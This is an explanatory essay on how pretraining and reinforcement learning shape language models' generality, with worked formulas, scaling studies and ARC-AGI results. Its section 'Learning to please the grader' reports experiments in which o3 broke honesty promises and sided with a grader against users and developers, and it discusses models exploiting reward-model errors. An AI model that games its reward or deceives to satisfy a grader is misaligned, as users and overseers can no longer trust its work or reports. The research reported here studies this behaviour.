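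Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation. They suspect that large language models have the same fault, and that it would hurt them most at creative work and at learning new things, where a model has to build on what it has already learned. They have little evidence that this is true of large models. Their experiment shows what gradient descent does with very narrow data, because the network only had to copy one picture. Encoding the symmetry of faces wouldn't help with that task, though it would help a network that had to draw thousands of faces.

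There is some evidence that scale makes models' internal representations more orderly. Minyoung Huh and colleagues report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as language models improve, the similarities they represent between things more closely match those in image models, even though language models learn from text and image models learn from pictures. But the comparison measures only these similarities. Two models could both represent a cat as more like a dog than a truck while each stores its information about cats in several unconnected pieces.

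## Adding goals to language models through reinforcement learning

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Pretraining doesn't favour a correct answer over a common wrong one. Since 2024, developers have followed pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. This has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes them more general.

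### Predicting an answer and getting it right

Suppose "17 × 24 =" appears many times in the training text. The right answer, 408, follows it 60 per cent of the time, and 398, a common slip, follows it the other 40 per cent. If the model gives 408 a probability of p and 398 the rest, its average loss is

loss = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The pretraining loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives 408 a probability, p, of 0.6. A model that gave 408 a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.85, so pretraining would push it back towards getting the answer wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for writing 408 and 0 for anything else, its average reward is p, which is highest when the model always writes 408.

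A pretrained model can still act as though it had a goal, because much of its training text comes from people pursuing goals. When given the opening of a chess game, it tends to continue with strong moves if the players are masters and weak moves if they are beginners. The goal comes from the people the model is imitating, so it changes with the input. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the same kind of outcome whatever the input.

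OpenAI trained ChatGPT in 2022 partly with rewards from a second network that predicted which of two answers people would prefer. Such a network makes mistakes, and a model trained against it for long enough learns to give answers that score well without being good. A newer method uses a program to check answers and rewards the ones that pass. OpenAI's o1 model showed in 2024 how well this could work, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

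### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's first model of this kind, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and learned by reward alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. Training repeated four steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer and sample 16 attempts from the model, each with some reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. Check each attempt automatically. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. (A second reward, with equal weight, goes to attempts in the required format.)
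3. Compare each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group.
4. Change the weights so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and worse ones less likely.

The third step gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at 17 × 24 and gets one right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

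| Reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 58 | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 17 × 25 = 425, without subtracting the extra 17 | 425 | 0 | −0.58 |
| A guess | 400 | 0 | −0.58 |

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training discourages the good method at the start of the third attempt exactly as much as the guess. Such mistakes average out only over many questions. Two other terms in the formula keep updates small. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing an attempt's probability, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

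If all the attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a question 15 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the question once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6 per cent. R1-Zero therefore needed pretraining, because a network with random weights would almost never earn a reward, like MuZero in Montezuma's Revenge.

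R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, on about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Both of the later scores are well above the average for human competitors. The model's reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, often after writing "wait".

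Longer reasoning helps for the same reason Sutskever gave for depth, which is that it lets a network do more steps of computation in sequence. A network has a fixed number of layers, but it runs through all of them again for each token it writes, and each pass can use the reasoning already written. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at training step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

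The model was much less impressive outside mathematics, code and science. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added examples to imitate and rewards from networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model could learn to exploit errors in those rewards.

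### A curve with a ceiling

Reward training raises a score that cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its gains must eventually stop. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the whole course of training with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the score after compute C, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Take a model that starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with M at 1,000 hours on one graphics chip and B at 1:

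| Chip-hours | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to test the formula, mostly on mathematics problems. In their largest run, they trained a model with 8 billion weights and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours. The curve closely predicted the model's performance over the next 50,000. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so this is evidence for the continuation premise within one kind of task.

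The performance ceiling depended on the method. Calculating the network's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the margin of error of about 0.02. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short trial would have made the worse settings look better. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reward-training compute.

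The precision result fits Amodei's hypothesis, since numerical stability is on his list. But a team that overlooked numerical precision could have mistaken the ceiling of its own method for a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Once Khatri's team combined their best choices, undoing any one of them barely changed the ceiling, though it usually made training less efficient.

### What the gains cost

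In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord used OpenAI's published graphs to estimate how much computation these gains required. Letting o1 reason for 100 times as long raised its AIME accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

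Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. He assumed that using about 1,000 times more compute to run a model improves it as much as one such step. Reward training needs twice as many factors of ten for the same improvement, so matching one step would take a million times as much reward training. The early increases added little to total training compute because developers started with almost no reward training. Once reward training uses as much compute as pretraining, which xAI's Grok 4 seemed to have reached, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

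The estimate of a million depends heavily on the figure of 1,000, for which Ord cites Jones and Epoch AI. In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times the training had about the same effect as using 15 times the compute during play. At that rate, a hundred times the training would be equivalent to 225 times the compute during play, and squaring 225 gives about 50,000 instead of a million.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the more basic objection that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the graphs had few points. Better methods can also change the slope. With each tenfold increase in compute, Khatri's recipe improved more than twice as much as an older method, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the benefit comes through longer reasoning, which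 costs money every time someone uses the model, but adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year.

Results from 2026 suggest that further reinforcement learning was still improving language models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that it also rose on tasks held out of training. Microsoft AI (2026) designed its training method to sustain such gains over many thousands of steps.

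In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line, which has no ceiling, and an S-shaped curve, which levels off but looks nearly straight in the middle, to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The two fits were hard to tell apart. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on code began to level off. Both curves predicted later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

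Pretraining affects how much a model gains from rewards. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where they could afford to vary both phases. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, trained them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then rewarded four sizes of model for solving puzzles. The scores followed

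score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − 20)

where C is the number of operations spent on reward training and L is the pretraining loss. The first term is higher when L is lower. The slope g, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, was larger for models that had trained on more games. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text.

The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also grew with total compute, rising from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million weights. When total compute was small, using more of it for pretraining worked better, because a weak model gets too few rewards to learn from.

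### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning was following the same path that pretraining took from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and were now adding many other tasks. He argued that they wanted enough variety for the model to generalise and were not trying to teach it every skill, just as pretraining does not try to cover every sentence.

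Patel asked why it should then matter whether a program can check a task. Amodei replied that models already generalised substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, though he gave no measurements. He was about 90 per cent confident that what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

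Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but today's models resemble the first. Sutskever suspected that developers choose training tasks similar to the benchmarks they want models to do well on. That would explain how a model can score highly on tests and still, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the original.

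Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives a more technical reason to expect narrow gains. Late in pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of information. A reward for success or failure provides at most 1 bit, and may come only after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or a million in a long task. Ord suggests that this much information is enough to make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, but will bring fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with GPT-3. He also warns that bits differ in value, since learning whether a solution works matters more than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

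Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the sceptics so far. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training made it better at coding, but not at every other task. Training the models to imitate worked solutions usually harmed other abilities more than reward training did, especially in Gemma.

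One explanation for why reinforcement learning helps on some new tasks and not others is that a model answers a problem by choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Training makes the model more likely to choose strategies that worked on the training problems, even on new problems that only look similar. If it trains on mathematics problems that mostly reward algebraic shortcuts, it may try a shortcut on a planning problem that requires checking every case. On this account, whether training helps on a new task depends on whether that task needs the same strategies.

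These experiments don't refute Amodei's claim that generalisation comes with variety, because they covered only one or two subjects, which is about as narrow as the novels GPT-1 was trained on. The improvement Meta reports on held-out tasks is more encouraging, but Meta doesn't say how much those tasks differed from the training ones. Nearly all such tests also use tasks with checkable answers, because researchers need a score. R1-Zero's weak writing is therefore some of the clearest public evidence on tasks without checkable answers, but R1-Zero had very narrow reward training.

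### New abilities or better use of old ones

Reward training might only make a model use its existing abilities more reliably, even on the tasks it rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries at each problem and counting it as solved if any try succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one try, its chance of solving it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

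The example below shows why the number of tries matters. Before training, the model usually fails at problem A and nearly always fails at problem B. Training makes it reliable at A but removes the approach that occasionally solved B.

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average, one try | Average, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

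Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The reward-trained versions did better on one try, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 per cent more problems within 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the original model's successful attempts at 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. Some of the original models' attempts at contest problems included the kind of self-checking that R1-Zero developed.

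Later studies found more mixed results. On easy chess puzzles, training mostly made Shen and colleagues' models more likely to choose correct moves they already ranked highly. On hard puzzles, it sometimes moved a correct move with a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three choices, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. The models learned to consider more moves but not to look further ahead, and they still did poorly on sequences longer than five moves.

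Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 tries and often found the same loss as Yue. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, reward training raised success from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one try and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 tries. In a separate comparison, about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the original model. These strategies may not be new, since the original might have used them if it had given a hundred more answers. Meta also reports steady gains in the share of problems that Muse Spark solves at least once in 16 tries, though these were problems it was trained on.

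"Sharpening" probably describes much reward training accurately, but sharpening can still produce important abilities. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof in about one of every thousand attempts. If training raises its reliability on each step to 95 per cent, it will complete the proof about 60 per cent of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do a task that was practically out of reach before, and further training can reward its successes.

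### Whether intelligence needs goals

Some researchers give reward a much larger role than the final stage of training a language model. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that an agent maximising reward in a rich environment would develop most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. In their example, a squirrel trying to get enough food needs to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its stores and anticipate rivals. Perception, movement, memory and social understanding therefore all develop because they serve a single goal.

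This argument applies the feature-prioritisation premise to an environment instead of a dataset. The environment has to be rich, because MuZero's model could discard anything that didn't affect the score of the one game it was learning. "Reward Is Enough" offers no guarantee about how long learning would take, and evolution needed an enormous number of lives to produce a squirrel.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that real agents have several conflicting aims, such as speed and safety. Combining these into one number fixes the trade-off in advance, whereas an agent that tracks them separately can adjust when priorities change. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved that no reward based only on the current situation and action can express certain tasks. One such task is to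 keep walking round a ring in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If both directions earn the maximum reward, then both moves are equally good at every point, so an agent that keeps turning back also earns the maximum. Giving the agent a memory of its last step solves this case, so the result limits how designers can write rewards more than what a reward-driven agent could learn.

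Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that predicting the next token is not a real goal for a language model, because the prediction doesn't change the world. He defines intelligence, following the computer scientist John McCarthy, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Without a goal, he argued, no action is better or worse than another, so the model can't learn from how its actions turn out. Patel answered that reward-trained models do have a goal when they solve mathematics problems. Sutton thought that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions was very different from learning how the world responds to one's actions.

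Sutton is right about pretraining alone, as the example of 408 and 398 shows. His objection is weaker against a model like R1-Zero, which changed its behaviour according to whether its answers worked. Patel later argued that imitation and reward complement each other, since a model must first learn enough by imitation to earn any rewards. Shen's chess results support that. But R1-Zero's goal lasts for one answer, someone else chooses it, and learning stops when developers release the model. These differences from an animal matter most in jobs that require months of learning from the results of earlier decisions.

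In the 2026 interview, Patel raised the related objection that a system with the core of human learning would not need specially built training tasks to learn Excel or a web browser. He noted that this might not be Sutton's own view. Amodei answered that trained models are already very good at learning within a long input. Researchers can directly test how quickly models pick up unfamiliar tasks compared with people.

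In his interview, Sutskever gave another reason to think goals matter. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions work like a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. R1-Zero had no such estimate, so its training treated a promising attempt with one slip the same as a guess.

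### Learning to please the grader

Reward training strengthens whatever earns reward, which may differ from what the developers wanted. For example, game agents trained to collect a coin learned to run to the end of the level instead. A language model can also learn about the process that scores its answers. If it learns what that process rewards and does that, it will score as well as a model that tries to do what its developers intend. Nobody can tell the two models apart as long as the process rewards what the developers intend.

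Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Their method had three steps:

1. Make two copies of the same version of the model.
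2. Train one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Train the other on documents that swap these preferences.
3. Give both copies a coding task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest, and compare how often they break it.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
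|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly followed whichever preference it had been trained to believe the grader held. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly.

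They also tried harmless preferences, such as using double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. This suggests that reward training increased attention to the grader in particular, rather than to instructions in general, although the trend was stronger on some tests than others. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

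One possible cause is the very variety that optimists hope will produce general ability. Suppose a model has a separate habit for each training environment and also a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Each habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy. All of them succeed equally often where they apply, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.1. With 100 rounds in total, the results are:

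| Environments | Rounds that strengthen each habit | Rounds that strengthen the general strategy | Odds of the general strategy against a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | about 1 to 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | about 5 to 1 |

The general strategy wins when training is varied because every environment strengthens it. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model with the same tendency. In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start, but the less likely it is, the more varied the training has to be. When starting probability and variety are plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. It is still a hypothesis that more varied training has this effect on real models.

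The breadth premise also relies on training to strengthen whatever helps in many environments. Working out what an unfamiliar grader will reward is a general ability, so reward-seeking doesn't count against the forecast that scaled-up models will be general, but it makes their goals harder to control. Varied training helped the coin-collecting agents because a few levels put the coin somewhere other than the end, which distinguished seeking the coin from heading for the end. Varying the graded tasks can't distinguish reward-seeking from good intentions in the same way, because the grader's judgement decides the reward on every task.

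## Testing adaptation to unfamiliar tasks with ARC-AGI

Pretraining and reward training have given language models high scores on many tests. But a model could earn such scores by training on material similar to every test and still fail at a task unlike any it had seen. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a set of puzzles to test whether a system can solve unfamiliar tasks. For four years, language models solved almost none of them. By November 2026 the best models solved over 90 per cent of the original puzzles and did about as well on two harder versions, although their scores on the newest version depended heavily on the software around them.

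### Skill and intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have some general ability to learn. Chess skill is much weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine, because engineers can produce it by writing their own knowledge of chess into the program or by supplying more training data.

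Chollet's example is a program with a table of video game situations and a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in its table and copies the action. With enough entries, it could play any video game extremely well. But adding entries never helps it handle situations less similar to those in its table, and if the rules change, someone has to fill in the table again.

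In outline, Chollet's measure of intelligence is the average over many tasks of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system starts with, and experience is what it gains from practising the task. The difficulty increases as the test differs more from the practice. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at the same task, each starting with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. If one needs 9 units of practice and the other needs 999, the first is 100 times as intelligent by this measure, because its knowledge and practice total 10 units rather than 1,000.

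This objection to inferring generality from scale is strong because it accepts the optimists' evidence that larger models trained on more data become skilled at more tasks. But their experience grows along with their skill, so the ratio of skill to experience may not improve. Chollet thought the deep networks of 2019 worked much like his table. He allowed that later networks might generalise better, but said researchers could show this only with tasks that a system's developers had not anticipated.

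### Three versions of the test

Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 600 hidden, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. In this simplified example, R, G and B are red, green and blue squares, a dot is an empty square and a slash starts a new row.

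| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R . . / . . B / . . . | . . . / . . . / R . B |
| Second example | . G . / . R . / . . . | . . . / . G . / . R . |
| Test | B . G / . . R / . . . | ? |

The coloured squares fall to the bottom and pile up, so the answer has blue at the bottom left and green on top of red at the right: . . . / . . G / B . R.

Every puzzle in this version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

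A computer can also try to solve such puzzles by brute force, testing one rule after another until one fits the examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist this. Released in March 2025, it has the same format, but its puzzles require longer chains of reasoning. With 100 basic operations, there are 100 one-step rules to test but 100 million four-step rules. People took an average of five minutes per puzzle, and at least two members of the public solved each one.

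ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed actions. Nobody explains the objects, the rules or the goal. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to try actions to discover which part of the picture it controls, what the guards do and how to win.

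An agent could find the answers by trying everything, so ARC Prize scores it by comparing its number of actions with the number people needed on their first attempt. At launch, ARC Prize divided the human number by the agent's and squared the result, so an agent that took 20 actions on a level where people took 10 would score 25 per cent. An agent can therefore get a low overall score by solving levels inefficiently as well as by failing them.

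### The scores from 2020 to 2026

On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* puts the cost at about $200 per puzzle for the lower score and over $20,000 for the higher one. OpenAI later released a different version of o3.

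ARC-AGI-2 restored the gap between people and machines for about a year. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3 per cent on it. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored over 90 per cent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at negligible cost per puzzle, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In November, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure of 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-2.

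Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize runs every model with the same basic software, or "harness", which is the standard setup in the table. It also runs some models with software that uses features their developers provide.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
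| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | |

The first two scores come from Zeng and colleagues, the third from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the GPT-6 Astra scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Fable 5.2 score comes from Mowshowitz. Faisal (2026) reports the remaining scores in *ARC Prize 2026*, along with a slightly higher 81.2 per cent for Fable 5.2, all from results ARC Prize published in December.

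### Pretraining, rewards and longer reasoning

Larger pretraining alone did not produce the rise in scores. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet estimates that developers scaled up language models about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5. Without reasoning training, these models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0 to around 10 per cent.

The number of weights can't be the explanation either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model with 176 billion weights, almost exactly as many as GPT-3. GPT-3 solved none of the easier puzzles, while Frieder's system scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, running for twelve hours on four modest graphics chips.

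Pretraining may still be necessary, since a model needs some early successes before rewards can strengthen them. Qwen almost certainly learned from far more text than GPT-3 did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

The jump from GPT-4o to o3 seems to come from reward training and the longer reasoning that comes with it. The two o3 results help to separate these causes. Using 172 times the computation raised o3's score by 12 percentage points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, extra computation could not have raised GPT-4o's score from 5 to 75.7 per cent. The model first had to be able to make good use of a long answer, which reward training teaches.

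Chollet regards o3 as a change of method rather than a success for scaling. He calls the method test-time adaptation because the system searches or learns while it works on a puzzle. Every leading entry in the 2024 ARC competition used some form of it, and some entries adjusted the network's weights using the puzzle's own examples. ARC Prize (2025) said reasoning systems were as important an invention as language models, and attributed much of that year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its own solution.

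Amodei would count reward training as part of the scaling hypothesis. Whether or not it belongs there, a forecast of ARC-AGI scores made in 2023 by extending the pretraining trend would have been badly wrong. The result therefore favours the view that scale and new methods make each other more useful.

### How much the test setup matters

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two setups, with several levels of reasoning effort in each. The standard setup discards a model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it writes. The setup adapted for Astra keeps the reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long. The costs are for the whole set of hidden games.

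| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Cost | Adapted score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard setup, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score and reduced the cost by about a third, probably because a model that works out the rules sooner takes fewer actions, and each action requires running the model again. On the adapted setup, effort hardly mattered. Astra did better with memory and no extra reasoning than with the most reasoning and no memory.

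OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup, but Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that fair comparisons require the same setup for everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for basing its claims about Astra on the higher score.

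ARC Prize is right when the aim is to compare companies, but the adapted setup seems fairer for judging whether a model can adapt, since people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapted setup also gives the model no hints about the games. Still, better memory can't account for the whole rise. Tripling Sol's score of 7.8 per cent gives about 23 per cent, and tripling its 13.3 per cent on the easier public games gives only 40 per cent, while Astra reached 99.9 per cent with the same kind of help.

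Zeng and colleagues built a system that gives the model memory and also has it write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 per cent without changing the model's weights. When the model scored below 80 on a game, they reran it at a higher setting and kept the better result, which inflates the figure somewhat. More importantly, the researchers had worked out a good strategy for this kind of game and supplied it to the model, so some of the generality in the result is theirs.

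GPT-6 Astra apparently came up with a similar strategy itself. Its notes on one game used its own compact code for objects, positions and plans, such as "extend 8 to 3; retract 10 to 2". In a separate trial, where it could write and run programs, it first wrote a maze solver to play tu93. It then added rules for combat and the patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the screen.

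Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, considers this a vindication because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. It less clearly supports his view that deep learning must be combined with other techniques to produce those models. If Astra learned to write them through ordinary training, a network can develop the symbolic part itself. OpenAI has not explained enough about how Astra works to establish whether it did.

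### Practice on similar puzzles

The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested had trained on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Such training can raise scores considerably. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer only on ARC puzzles, for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, far above GPT-4o, but only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that the practice puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles need. Faisal mentions another small model, with 76 million weights, that reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

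Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules and solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Combining it with the previous year's winning neural system gave 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard. A middling score on either of the first two tests is therefore weak evidence of general ability, because specialised systems can achieve one.

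*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that ARC-AGI may measure a talent for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems. These are serious objections to reading much into Vakde's or Case's systems, which do little besides solve ARC puzzles. They have less force against Astra and Fable, general-purpose models that also write software and answer questions about law.

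AI companies do not publish everything their models practise on, so leading models may have trained on many games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3. Such practice could have taught them how to approach an unfamiliar game, for instance by pressing each button once and watching what moves, though not the rules of the hidden games. That would be transfer, which the breadth premise predicts, but it would not show how far the transfer extends beyond games of this type.

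Frieder concluded that the system's results came from many choices about design, training and how to run the model, rather than from any single component. ARC Prize called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance, unlike most problems outside a test. Marcus also expects Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

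### Efficiency in a game and over a lifetime

Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, its designers expected that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. They tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions people needed. On the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, it learned from experience more efficiently than people.

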